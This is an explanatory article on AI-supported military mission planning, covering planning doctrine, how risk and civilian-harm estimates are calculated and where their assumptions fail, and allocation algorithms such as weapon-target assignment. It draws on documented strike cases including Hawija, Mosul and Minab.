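# AI-supported mission planning and the assumptions behind recommended courses of action

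## What mission planning tools do and who uses them

Mission planning means turning a task into instructions that people can carry out. Armed forces do it before every operation, and airlines, coastguards and police forces do something similar when they route aircraft, search an area of sea or schedule patrols. A mission planning tool is software that does part of this work. It may rate the danger of a route or divide a few aircraft among many requests. Some tools propose a whole course of action, which is a candidate plan for achieving a mission that states who does what, where and when. Most are decision support systems, which analyse a situation or propose options but leave the decision to a person.

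The military users are mainly staff officers, who prepare plans for a commander to approve. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, joint planning at the strategic level gives the US president and the secretary of defense options and advice. At the operational level, between national strategy and the single battle, it turns their guidance into specific activities. Planning at the operational level is hard, according to Hochfellner's *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (2026), because a headquarters runs several lines of effort at once, and reinforcing one may bring a local success while another runs out of strength too early. These interdependent choices are slow to work through by hand, which is a good part of software's appeal.

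### One mission, from task to order

An invented mission shows the steps. At 18:00 a brigade headquarters receives an order to bring forty trucks of medical supplies to a town by 06:00 the next morning. A short road crosses a river bridge to the town, and a longer road through the hills avoids the river. The trucks will be ready to leave at midnight. The brigade can spare one platoon of engineers and two air-defence vehicles. The opponent has drones and may have artillery within range of the bridge.

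The US Air Force teaches its officers to plan missions in seven steps. The syllabus of Air Command and Staff College's *Joint Campaigning* (2026) lists them: planning initiation, mission analysis, course of action development, analysis and wargaming, comparison, approval, and order development. Other forces divide the process differently, but the work is much the same. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes a planning phase with four components: mission analysis, then the development, analysis and decision of courses of action. Alliance staffs have their own manual, NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2019). The British government posted a new edition of it in June 2026.

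In planning initiation, the brigade staff reads the order and works out how much time it has. During mission analysis, it identifies what the task requires and what limits it, including whether all forty trucks are needed or only most of them, which roads the brigade may use, and what happens if the supplies come late. The staff also studies the opponent. Park and colleagues, two of whom work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency, divide this study into four stages, in which planners evaluate the battlespace, analyse it, assess the enemy's capabilities, and predict the enemy's courses of action. Park and colleagues warn that the whole plan depends heavily on that prediction, so an error in it affects everything that follows. For the convoy, the staff concludes that the opponent will watch the bridge with drones and shell it if a queue of trucks forms.

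The staff now develops three courses of action: send the whole convoy over the bridge, send it all through the hills, or split it between the two routes. In the wargame, officers play through each plan move by move, with one acting as the opponent. Someone notices that two air-defence vehicles cannot properly protect two roads. Someone else asks who will tow a broken-down truck off a narrow hill road in the dark.

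Comparing plans means judging them against common criteria, and the American military has standard ones. The Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines adequacy as whether a plan can accomplish the mission and follows the guidance planners received. Acceptability covers whether the plan is proportional, worth its cost, lawful, and supportable militarily and politically. A computer can check parts of adequacy fairly easily, such as whether forty trucks arrive by six. It is much less clear how to put a number on whether a plan is worth its cost, and a tool that ranks plans must either use such a number or leave that criterion out.

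The commander then decides, and the staff writes the orders. The commander does not have to choose the plan that ranked first in the comparison. A standing notice in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library* describes doctrine itself as official advice and the commander's judgment as paramount in all situations.

This sequence is a simplification, because staffs return to earlier steps. Air Command and Staff College teaches the first two steps as iterative and concurrent, and it spends two days on mission analysis and no more than one on any other step in that part of the course. If the wargame shows that the whole plan depends on the bridge, the engineers inspect it and the staff restarts the analysis with their findings.

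### What counts as an assumption

Much of what the brigade staff has written down by now is assumed rather than known. The formal American definition of a planning assumption comes from JP 5-0, the joint planning manual. Its 2020 edition defined an assumption as a specific supposition about the operational environment that planners hold to be true, without positive proof, because they cannot continue planning without it. The current edition, dated 1 July 2025, replaced that one.

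Planners test an assumption for validity, which is whether it is likely to be true, and for necessity, which is whether planning would stop without it. It is a fact that the bridge was standing at 16:00, because a drone photographed it, but its ability to bear loaded trucks after midnight is an assumption. This assumption is fairly valid if the engineers know the bridge's load rating and the river is low. It is necessary for the plan that uses the bridge and for the split plan, but not for the hill plan, which avoids the river. The assumption that the opponent will not attack tonight would be convenient, but it fails on validity. Planners call this assuming the problem away. A forecast for the following afternoon may be sound but still fail on necessity, since the convoy will have arrived by then.

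Planners use assumptions to fill gaps in their knowledge of future conditions, according to *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War*, a Small Wars Journal primer for joint planning groups. The primer recommends making only the assumptions that planning needs in order to continue. It also recommends working out what would happen if each assumption proved false, because the answers give the staff a list of branch plans, the alternatives it prepares in advance.

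The doctrine is meant for a short list of assumptions that people write, read and argue over, but software needs far more of them. A routing program for the convoy needs a travel time for every stretch of road and a crossing rate for the bridge. Each of these numbers is an assumption in the doctrinal sense if nobody has measured it for that night. No staff would list them all, and doing so would go against the primer's advice.

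### Four kinds of tool

It helps to sort planning tools by what goes in and what comes out, because that also shows where the assumptions enter.

An optimiser is an algorithm that searches for the plan with the best score that meets the constraints. A constraint is a condition a plan must meet before the tool will consider it, such as arrival by 06:00. The score comes from an objective function, the formula that the tool tries to push up or down. Suppose the staff wants the last truck to arrive as early as possible. The drive over the bridge takes 60 minutes, and the weight limit allows one truck across every six minutes. The hill road takes 180 minutes, with a truck leaving every three. If *n* trucks take the bridge and the rest take the hills, the last arrivals on the two roads, in minutes after midnight, are

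- bridge: 60 + 6(*n* − 1)
- hills: 180 + 3(40 − *n* − 1)

The score is the later of the two groups' finish times. The best split is 27 trucks over the bridge and 13 through the hills, with both groups finishing after 216 minutes, at 03:36. Sending all 40 trucks by one road would take until about 05:00.

If the bridge is weaker than the staff believed and can take a truck only every twelve minutes, the 27th truck reaches the town at 06:12 and the convoy misses its deadline. With the right figure, the optimiser would have sent 16 trucks over the bridge and 24 through the hills, and the last would have arrived at 04:09. Even the plan to send the whole convoy through the hills, which looked poor beside the optimum, would have succeeded. A plan is brittle if it performs well under its assumptions but badly when one of them fails. The optimiser searched correctly in both cases and only an input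 changed, but a commander can't tell from the output, "27 and 13", which input mattered.

A simulator tests a plan rather than proposing one. The user supplies the finished plan, together with rules for how vehicles move, how weapons hit and how the opponent behaves, and the program plays out the result. Since combat involves chance, analysts usually run the same plan many times and look at the spread of outcomes. A simulator might show the split convoy arriving whole in most runs and losing a third of its trucks in the others. The results depend on the behaviour written for the opponent, so the hill road will look safe if the simulated artillery never fires at it.

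A learned policy is a rule for choosing the next action in any situation, such as whether to send the next truck now or hold it. A computer acquires the rule by training, often through a very large number of practice runs in a simulator. The policy doesn't need a written plan, and it can react to an unexpected move by the opponent if training included something like it. But training also builds any flaws in the simulator into the policy's numerical weights, which no staff officer can read.

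Finally, language models take in text and produce text. A planner supplies the order, a description of the forces and terrain, and perhaps some pages of doctrine, and the model drafts courses of action in the format that a staff expects. Of the four kinds of tool, only this one accepts a commander's intent more or less as the commander would express it. The draft may even contain a paragraph headed "assumptions", but these may not be the assumptions on which the draft depends, since a model can write a plausible list for almost any plan.

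Working systems combine these methods. A language model may draft plans for a simulator to test, as the US Army's COA-GPT does, and an optimiser may fill in the timetable of a plan that a human sketched.

### From combat equations to language models

Attempts to calculate the outcome of a battle are much older than planning software. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, traces several of them. One is the work of Trevor Dupuy, an American colonel who expressed combat power as a product:

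*P* = *S* × *V* × *CEV*

Here *S* is the strength of the force, *V* stands for variable factors of environment and operation, and *CEV* is a combat effectiveness value, which includes factors such as leadership, training and morale. Dupuy calculates Red's CEV by multiplying Red's result in a battle by Blue's calculated power, then dividing by the product of Blue's result and Red's calculated power. If the two sides had equal calculated power and Red did twice as well, Red's value is 2. The CEV therefore reflects whatever the calculated power doesn't explain about the result, and it is available only after the battle. For a battle that has not happened, a planner must use the value from an earlier one and assume that it still holds.

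Gallitelli, an Italian army major, is suspicious of the whole tradition, and his best evidence is Vietnam. Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, brought systems analysis to the Pentagon, and the count of enemy dead became the measure of progress. Units inflated the counts to please their superiors. Gallitelli cites a later study in which only 2 per cent of American commanders considered body count an effective measure. But the failure was in the data and the choice of measure, and it doesn't show that calculation is useless. Gallitelli also acknowledges that Christopher Lawrence, drawing on a database of 752 battles between 1904 and 1991, found force ratios and casualty estimates useful. A 1988 US Congress publication on Joshua Epstein's rival model seems to strike about the right balance. It questioned the model's equations and its sensitivity to different assumptions,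 and warned against using any such model to predict a real war.

Mission planning tools grew out of artificial intelligence research. The early ones were knowledge-based, meaning that programmers wrote down the rules experienced officers follow and the computer applied them. Park and colleagues describe expert systems for assessing a military situation, which used one store of global knowledge to pick out the hypotheses worth considering and another of local knowledge to evaluate particular alternatives. Such systems are easy to inspect, since anyone can read the rule that produced an answer. During the build-up to the 1991 Gulf War, the US military used a program of this generation, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, to schedule the movement of troops and cargo. A decade later CADET, a research system for army planners, expanded an officer's outline of a course of action into a detailed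 timetable of tasks.

Genetic algorithms offered a way to search for plans without writing down every rule. The program scores a population of candidate plans, recombines parts of the better ones and repeats this over many generations. Schlabach, Hayes and Goldberg applied the method to ground combat in 1999 with FOX-GA, which scored plans in a fast and deliberately crude wargame. They designed it to give the staff several good plans that differed from one another, which makes sense if the score may not capture everything. In 2008 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began Deep Green, an attempt to build software that could interpret a commander's sketch on a map and simulate where the plan might lead.

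Machine learning came next, but its record in planning is thinner than the enthusiasm for it suggests. The end-to-end learned systems that Park and colleagues survey include one that keeps drone communications working under jamming and another that predicts signal strength underwater. Both are useful components, but neither comes close to planning an operation. Park and colleagues call existing operational planning systems fragmented and confined to single domains. Language models changed the situation because they can at least produce something in the form of an entire plan.

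### Who uses what in 2026

The best-documented system in wide use is the Maven Smart System, whose prime contractor is the software company Palantir. *Coalition Operations* (Probasco, Mayo and Kahn, September 2026), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as deployed broadly across US commands. The report examines four uses of such software among allies: building a shared picture of where everyone is, supporting decisions about targets, deciding which secrets a partner may see, and translating. Maven already provides some of these services. NATO adopted its own version quickly for a military bureaucracy. Initial security approval took six months and full approval took a year, while approval on American networks can take 18 months.

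None of those four uses consists of drafting and ranking whole courses of action. Targeting support comes closest, and a shared picture feeds every later step of a plan. But claims that "AI planning" is in service across the American military may refer to only some parts of planning. CSET describes Maven as a platform that gathers, analyses and displays data, and planning tools of any kind might draw on it.

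Maven may already use language models. Park and colleagues repeat reports that Anthropic's model Claude, as part of Maven, has helped to analyse intelligence and prioritise potential targets during military operations. This account is second-hand and again concerns targets. CSET adds that recent US government actions against Anthropic have made allies more worried about relying on American suppliers, so political changes could affect which model such a system uses.

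COA-GPT, an experimental system, is much closer to the kind of tool that recommends a plan. The Army Research Laboratory brought it to Project Convergence Capstone 6, the Army's largest experimental exercise, at Fort Irwin in California from 17 to 29 July 2026. An Army article on DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes a testbed that the laboratory has developed with an Army command-and-control directorate over more than four years. Officers can draw on a shared map to convey what they want, and researchers can swap the AI components in and out. The article presents the system as a way to cut planning time from days or hours to seconds, but this is the developers' ambition, and the article gives no measured result from the exercise to support it. Amar Marathe, who manages the programme, says the Army is "not replacing Soldiers with AI". The laboratory still lists among its open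 questions how generative AI will change planning staffs' duties and which new skills planners will need.

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced a prototype contract with Scale AI for Thunderforge, a system that was meant to bring AI-assisted planning first to the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Anduril and Microsoft were to contribute. We can't tell from the announcement how much of the two commands' planning now runs through the system, and the companies' descriptions of what it would do were promises about a product still under development.

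Evidence from outside the United States is mostly weaker. Israel's military acknowledged in 2023 that it used a system named Habsora, or "the Gospel", to help produce targets in Gaza. In 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, relying on unnamed intelligence officers, reported on another system, Lavender, which it described as marking individuals as suspected militants. The military disputed that account and called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence. Both systems concern targets, and neither is known to compose a full plan. For China, the *South China Morning Post* reported in 2024 that researchers at a college of the National Defence University had built a virtual commander in the laboratory for simulated wargames. Park and colleagues propose an architecture that South Korea or anyone else might build.

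Secrecy accounts for some of this. Park and colleagues, two of whom work in a national defence establishment, still conclude that security restrictions make it hard to judge from public information how technically mature course-of-action systems are. Armed forces may be using such tools more than they admit, and companies have an incentive to let customers believe they are.

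## How planning tools calculate risk

Before a planning tool can compare a route over a bridge with one along a hill road, it needs a number for the danger on each. The arithmetic is simple, mostly multiplication and addition, but the inputs are less reliable. Every step from the reports to a finished score rests on an assumption that may not suit the night of the mission.

### From reports to expected loss

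The staff first lists the harmful events that could happen to the convoy. For the bridge, it lists an artillery strike on the waiting trucks and a bridge closure that makes the supplies late. Any event missing from the list gets a probability of zero, even though nobody decided that it should. If no one thinks of contaminated fuel, the score will be the same as if the fuel were certain to be clean.

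Each event then needs a probability. Suppose convoys crossed the bridge on 60 earlier nights and the opponent shelled them on three. Dividing three by 60 gives a 5 per cent chance of shelling, but this estimate applies tonight only if conditions are similar. The earlier convoys may have been shorter or crossed before the opponent had drones, and the opponent can change its pattern of strikes.

The record for the hill road is thinner. Twenty convoys have used it without an attack, so a program that divides zero by twenty will calculate the risk as zero. Yet if the true chance of attack were 14 per cent a night, twenty quiet nights in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. It is also a mistake to assume that nothing is there because a sensor found nothing. If the staff puts the chance of a gun hidden in the hills at 20 per cent, and sends a drone that would find such a gun six times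 out of ten, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance of a gun to about 9 per cent, which is still well above zero.

Finally each event needs a cost, and the costs must share one scale or the program can't add them. Expected loss is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability:

*E* = *p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*c*ₙ

Here *p* is the probability of an event and *c* its cost. Let the unit be one truck, and let a late delivery be as bad as losing *x* trucks. Shelling at the bridge would destroy six trucks, and the bridge has a 10 per cent chance of closing long enough to make the convoy late. In the hills there is a 20 per cent chance of accidents that cost three trucks, and a 4 per cent chance of arriving late. The expected losses are

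- bridge: 0.05 × 6 + 0.10*x* = 0.3 + 0.10*x*
- hills: 0.20 × 3 + 0.04*x* = 0.6 + 0.04*x*

The two routes are equally risky when *x* is 5. If the staff thinks a late delivery is as bad as losing three trucks, the bridge is safer. If it thinks a late delivery is as bad as losing ten, the hills are safer. Drone photographs can't determine how many trucks a late delivery is worth, so somebody has to choose a value, and here that choice decides the ranking.

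### Routes with several legs

A route with several legs calls for a different formula, because a vehicle has to survive every leg to arrive. If *s* is the chance of surviving a leg, the chance of completing a route of *k* legs is

*S* = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₖ

If a route has ten legs and each has a 99 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing the whole route is about 90 per cent. If the true figure for each leg is 98 per cent, the chance falls to about 82 per cent, so a small error in the estimate for each leg produces a large error for the route.

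Multiplying survival probabilities like this is correct only if the legs are independent, meaning that what happens on one leg doesn't change the odds on another. Robotics researchers routinely assume this. *Bi-objective trail-planning for a robot team orienteering in a hazardous environment* (2024) does so for robots that may be destroyed on the way. The assumption makes safe routes easier to compute because logarithms turn a product into a sum. If a program gives each road a "length" equal to minus the logarithm of its survival probability, the safest route becomes the shortest one, which computers can find very quickly. *The Team Surviving Orienteers Problem* (2016) uses the same method to work out which places a robot can reach with an acceptable chance of survival. *SafeRNet* (2018), a scheme for routing ordinary cars, assumes independence "for simplicity sake".

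The true survival probabilities are usually unknown as well, so the robot planner in *Learning to Assess Danger from Movies for Cooperative Escape Planning* (2022) puts estimates into the formula. It limits the effect of errors in those estimates by sending the team along only the first leg of the best path before calculating again. A convoy on a road network could do the same, but an aircraft deep in defended airspace has fewer chances to replan.

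It is hard to defend the assumption that the risks on different road links are independent when the threat is roadside bombs, because whoever buried one may have buried others nearby. *Network routing in a dynamic environment* (2011) describes a choice among three routes under this threat. The calculation can treat the links as independent or use conditional probabilities, such as the chance of a bomb on one link given a bomb on its neighbour. Conditional probabilities are more realistic, but the planner must estimate many more numbers, and the paper treats that estimation as the planner's main task.

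Dependence between failures can make the risk lower than the formula suggests. Suppose a message must pass through three radio relays, each with a 5 per cent chance of failing. The message gets through 86 per cent of the time if the relays fail independently, but 95 per cent of the time if all three draw power from one station and fail only when it does. *Robust Routing in Interdependent Networks* (2017) examines this kind of shared supplier, for which multiplying the individual probabilities no longer works.

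### Five aircraft and one shared cause

A commander who sends out several aircraft faces the opposite problem. Five aircraft might each have a 2 per cent chance of loss. The dangers could be separate, such as five unrelated mechanical faults, or they could have a single source, such as a missile battery that intelligence missed and that would destroy the whole formation if it were there.

| | Independent risks | One shared cause |
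|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.1 aircraft | 0.1 aircraft |
| Chance of losing none | 90.4% | 98% |
| Chance of losing exactly one | 9.2% | 0% |
| Chance of losing all five | about 3 in a billion | 2% |

Expected loss is 0.1 aircraft in both columns because averages add up the same way whether or not the risks are linked. The chance of losing all five aircraft is 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion, if the risks are independent, but 0.02 if a single shared cause would bring down all five. An air force that could replace one aircraft but not five would care mostly about that chance, and a tool that displays only "0.1" doesn't show it.

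Real cases fall somewhere between the columns, but even a small shared risk makes losing all five aircraft much more likely. If only a quarter of each aircraft's 2 per cent risk comes from the hidden battery, the chance of losing all five is about 0.5 per cent, more than a million times the independent figure. Linked risks also affect the choice of protective measures. The risk analyst Tony Cox argued in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (2009) that when the measures' benefits are correlated, picking from the top of a ranked list can give a worse result than choosing them as a set. For example, the top two measures might both guard against the same battery.

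### Risk matrices

Many organisations don't multiply likelihood by severity and instead use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Each cell has a rating, often a colour from green to red. Matrices are appealing because an officer who could not defend an estimate of "5 per cent" can usually defend "unlikely". But in 2008 Cox proved that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

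Suppose the brigade's matrix has a likelihood band called "possible", from 20 to 60 per cent, and counts losing up to four trucks as minor and losing five to twenty as serious. An ambush with a 55 per cent chance of destroying four trucks is possible and minor, with an expected loss of 2.2 trucks. A landslide with a 25 per cent chance of destroying five trucks is possible and serious, so the matrix rates it higher, although its expected loss is only 1.25 trucks. The matrix also gives the landslide the same rating as a 55 per cent chance of losing twenty trucks, an expected loss nearly nine times as large. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists the first fault as risk inversion and the second as range compression, among 24 problems with the method.

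Moving the boundaries between cells does not stop a risk matrix from rating a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose two adjacent cells are in the same likelihood band and the more severe cell has the higher rating. One risk lies just on the milder side of their shared edge, at the top of the band, and another lies just across the edge, at the bottom of the band. Their severities are almost equal, so the more likely risk is larger, but the matrix rates it lower. Under Cox's theorem, a matrix can ensure that every red risk exceeds every green one only if no red cell shares an edge with a green cell, so a third colour must separate them. Comparisons with that middle colour remain unreliable.

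How often this matters depends on the risks. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains the proof plainly, notes that the basic calculation of ranking errors assumes likelihood and severity are unrelated. If more severe events are less likely, a random ranking can be more accurate than the matrix. For example, a cruder grid for the forty trucks might rate a risk "medium" if either its probability or the share of the convoy at stake exceeds one half, and "low" otherwise. A 60 per cent chance of losing six trucks would be medium, with an expected loss of 3.6 trucks, while a 35 per cent chance of losing sixteen would be low, with an expected loss of 5.6. The grid ranks such pairs in the wrong order, whereas a coin toss would rank half of them correctly.

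Wolters Kluwer, a software and publishing company, reproduces a passage in which Cox acknowledges that risk matrices can be very useful when likelihood and severity rise together. He adds that the opposite pattern, where more severe events are less likely, may be common in practice. That seems true of military planning, where breakdowns happen daily and the loss of a whole formation is rare.

Defenders of risk matrices mostly argue that they are useful in practice. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes on risk management, concedes that inexperienced or biased people can produce misleading ratings, but finds matrices effective for getting timely results in a well-run workshop. He also complains that Cox's paper used a poor table of consequences and lacked proper descriptions of likelihood. Better definitions would help people agree on a cell, but they wouldn't change the geometry on which Cox's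 proof relies. Real data provide a stronger reply. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) built a matrix for infections from tainted blood, where the more severe harms are rarer. They confirmed Cox's concern but found that its practical scope was limited in that case.

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments, with 2,699 participants in total, in which a matrix did not always help people understand risk better than plain text did. Labels that showed how steeply the scales rose improved comprehension.

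Krisper would replace matrices with fully quantitative methods. That is sound advice where the numbers exist, but a staff with no data on landslides would still lack the numbers those methods need. A matrix seems tolerable for getting officers to discuss which dangers deserve attention. Its ratings are a bad input for an optimiser, which will add and multiply them as if a 4 were exactly twice a 2.

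### Estimating civilian harm before a strike

Armed forces also estimate the harm an attack may do to civilians, because the law of war forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. CICDE (2014), the French forces' joint doctrine centre, describes its estimate as a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework. The American procedure appears in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which the military has since replaced with a classified edition.

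The American procedure has up to five levels. An analyst draws a hazard area around the target, sized for the weapon, and checks whether it contains homes, schools or other protected places. If it doesn't, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. If it does, the analyst moves up a level, where a more refined analysis may allow a smaller area with restrictions on the weapon and its use. A "low" estimate still leaves some risk, because at the first three levels the edge of the area marks where a person standing unprotected would have a chance of serious wounds below 10 per cent.

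Only the fifth level produces a number of casualties. For each building the analyst calculates

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25. If an attack would affect 3,000 square feet of an apartment block with eight people per 1,000 square feet at night, the estimate is six casualties with a factor of 0.25 and 24 with a factor of 1. In the 2015 edition, the commander compares the total with a limit in the rules of engagement, and a strike above the limit needs approval from the secretary of defense or the president unless they have delegated that authority.

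The population figure normally comes from a table of how many people a building of that type usually holds in that region, by day and by night. This default assumes that past occupancy represents present occupancy. Analysts may replace the table's figure with an estimate based on current observation, but the Joint Chiefs consider that estimate valid only while the observation continues. Observers can also misread what they see. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes a New York Times finding that American strike planners relied on theories of daily life that took little account of Ramadan, the midday heat or Islamic State orders that forced civilians to move.

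The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that the method assumes weapons work as designed. It omits people whose presence nobody can predict, such as passers-by and passengers in cars. It also omits secondary explosions, which happen when a strike sets off munitions or fuel at the target. The weapon data assume rolling terrain and soft soil, but the hazard can reach much further on flat, open ground. The Joint Chiefs therefore instruct staffs never to present an estimate as a precise casualty count.

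Judging strikes one at a time can also miss long-term harm to civilians. *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022) describes a review of the 2017 battle for Raqqa, Syria, by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND found that coalition forces concentrated on the casualty risk of each strike and largely ignored the lasting effect on people's livelihoods.

Excluding secondary explosions from the estimate had terrible consequences at Hawija, Iraq, in June 2015, when Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory. The estimate was that the strike would affect one shed, according to The Intercept (2022), but the factory reportedly held more than 18,000 kilograms of explosive material. The blast killed at least 70 civilians, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike*. The chief of targets at US Central Command,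 which runs American operations in the Middle East, nevertheless called the estimate a "perfectly accurate CDE call" (CDE stands for collateral damage estimate). That description was defensible under the method's rules, but the estimate was useless for predicting what would happen when someone bombed a bomb factory. According to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, a Dutch investigation found that a Dutch officer with the power to veto the strike knew the damage might exceed the estimate.

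### Old records and missing people

An estimate can also go out of date. In another Dutch strike that Just Security examined, seven weeks passed between the estimate and the attack. By then the Islamic State members who had used the building appeared to have left. Two families were moving out to escape nearby bombing when the strike killed everyone in the building.

The worst recent case is the American strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, 120 of them children, and Iranian figures are higher. Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), cites a New York Times report on the US military's preliminary findings. Central Command officers had set the target coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, and the school building had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. An estimate of civilian harm based on that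 data would have left out the pupils.

Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials said an analyst wrote a note in 2019 about changes at the site but stored it in a system separate from the main targeting database. Some Central Command staff apparently expected Maven to catch stale or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

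CNN's sources put more of the blame on commanders. In *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, Straight Arrow News relays their claim that the databases flagged some Iranian target records as outdated and that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of the sources cited expediency. These accounts rest on unnamed officials, and the US government had neither confirmed nor denied CNN's report, but they agree that the record was old. If CNN's sources are right, a warning label was not enough because nobody had to resolve it before the strike.

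On 17 March 2017, American forces in Mosul bombed two snipers on the second floor of a building where more than 100 civilians were sheltering. Planners lacked current data on who was inside because bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and earlier observation had suggested that few civilians were likely to be there. Pentagon investigators concluded that explosives in the house held more than four times the explosive weight of the bomb, Connecticut Public (2017) reported. According to Defense Daily, a trade publication, planners had skipped even an informal risk estimate because the snipers were an immediate threat to Iraqi troops. The investigating general found that the officer who approved the strike would have refused had he known about the civilians. John Emery, a scholar of military ethics, told Defense Daily that the planners had assumed away a high probability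 of civilian casualties.

### Estimates and outcomes

The obvious test of the method is to compare many estimates with what investigators later found, but no such comparison seems to have been published. A Joint Staff study called for such a check in 2010, but a 2018 study co-authored by Larry Lewis, an analyst of civilian harm, stated that nobody had ever calibrated the American process against real-world data. It acknowledged that errors could run in either direction, so better calibration might sometimes permit strikes that commanders now avoid.

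Software has not filled the gap. A 2019 Air Force document quoted by Defense Daily describes a computer tool called DCiDE as mandatory for these analyses, but when Lewis was asked whether it was effective, he replied that "we don't really have an answer". According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon says that the process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. That may be true of blast and fragments, which engineers can test on a range, but it is less reassuring about estimates of how many people are in a house.

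Outside investigators have mostly compared official counts after strikes with their own, which doesn't test the estimates made before strikes. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal surveyed 103 coalition strikes in northern Iraq on the ground. Twenty had caused civilian casualties, Khan told PBS in *Report finds disparities in civilian deaths from U.S.-led ISIS bombing campaign*, and about half of those had no discernible target nearby. One strike in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate that the coalition acknowledged, according to Common Dreams (2017). For Raqqa, the coalition initially counted 178 dead, while outside groups verified about 774 and gave a high estimate of 1,600, as Baldor reported for the Associated Press. If the official counts miss this many deaths, checking the estimates against them would make the estimates look more accurate than they are.

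The individual cases have the opposite bias. Hawija and Mosul are well documented because they went so badly, and nobody investigates a strike that hurt fewer people than the analyst predicted. The two cases show particular ways an estimate can fail, but not how often it does.

Poor record-keeping makes it harder to compare pre-strike estimates with actual casualties. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) describes commands that kept their data on separate spreadsheets, and an officer who knew data was missing but couldn't say how much. When Khan analysed the Pentagon's casualty assessments together for *The Civilian Casualty Files* (2021), military officials admitted they had never done so. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) attributes 153 civilian deaths in 2025 to three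 strikes in Yemen. Its table gives the date, place and numbers killed and injured for each strike, but no pre-strike estimate.

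## How planning tools allocate scarce resources

The brigade needs more than a risk score for each road to decide where to put its two air-defence vehicles, because a vehicle that guards the bridge can't also guard the hills. The same problem arises whenever several tasks need the same few aircraft, search teams or missiles. These are allocation problems, and software has handled some versions for decades.

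To split a convoy between two roads, a planning tool needs an objective function, constraints, and decision variables, which are the quantities the planner controls. Here the decision variables are the numbers of vehicles on each road, and the main constraint is that the brigade has only two roads.

Weapon-target allocation is the standard military version, and *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) sets it out in full. Let *x*ᵢⱼ be the number of weapons of type *j* fired at target *i*, *q*ᵢⱼ the chance that one of them misses, *a*ᵢ the value of the target, and *D*ⱼ the number of weapons of type *j* available. The program chooses whole numbers *x*ᵢⱼ to

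- maximise Σᵢ *a*ᵢ(1 − Πⱼ *q*ᵢⱼ^*x*ᵢⱼ)
- subject to Σᵢ *x*ᵢⱼ ≤ *D*ⱼ for every *j*

The product is the chance that every weapon fired at a target misses, so a second missile adds less than the first. Multiplying the chances assumes that the misses are independent, as it did for the legs of a route. If two missiles fly to a position that a rocket launcher left an hour ago, both miss, and the second adds nothing. Someone also has to supply the values *a*ᵢ, as with the number of trucks a late delivery is worth.

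This version ignores the cost of ammunition. The 2026 paper adds the cost of firing as a second objective, which usually produces a set of plans, called a Pareto frontier, instead of a single best plan. Within that set, a plan that destroys more always costs more. If a tool shows the commander only one of these plans, its designers have already decided how much extra damage justifies firing another missile.

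### Searching for the best plan

The most obvious method is to score every possible plan and keep the best. If ten search teams can each go to any of ten sectors, there are 10 billion plans, and a computer that scores a billion a second finishes in ten seconds. With twenty teams and twenty sectors, the same computer would need more than three billion years.

*How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014) credits Lloyd and Witsenhausen with proving that weapon-target allocation is NP-complete. In practice, this means that no known method solves every large case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Particular cases can be much easier. The paper shows that if the number of targets stays fixed, a program can get as close to the best plan as the user likes in a manageable time. Ravindra Ahuja and colleagues reported in 2007 that they had found exact solutions to problems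 with up to 80 weapons and 80 targets.

Greedy search builds a plan one step at a time and always takes the step that adds most to the score. It is very fast, but it never reverses a choice. Suppose a helicopter can lift ten tonnes, three crates weigh six, five and five tonnes, and the score is the tonnage delivered. Greedy search loads the six-tonne crate first and then cannot add either of the others, so it delivers six tonnes, whereas loading the two five-tonne crates would have delivered ten.

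Branch and bound can find the best plan and prove that it is the best. The program splits the plans into groups, or branches, and works out a limit that no plan in a group could exceed. Say it has already found the load of two five-tonne crates. No load that includes the six-tonne crate can exceed the helicopter's ten tonnes, so the program discards that branch without checking the plans in it. With three crates this saves almost no work, but with forty the discarded branch would contain about 550 billion combinations. The method is slow when the limits are loose, because the program can then discard very little. If the user stops it early, the program can still report how far its best plan might be from the optimum. If it has found a 96-tonne plan and a limit of 100, no plan could deliver more than four extra tonnes.

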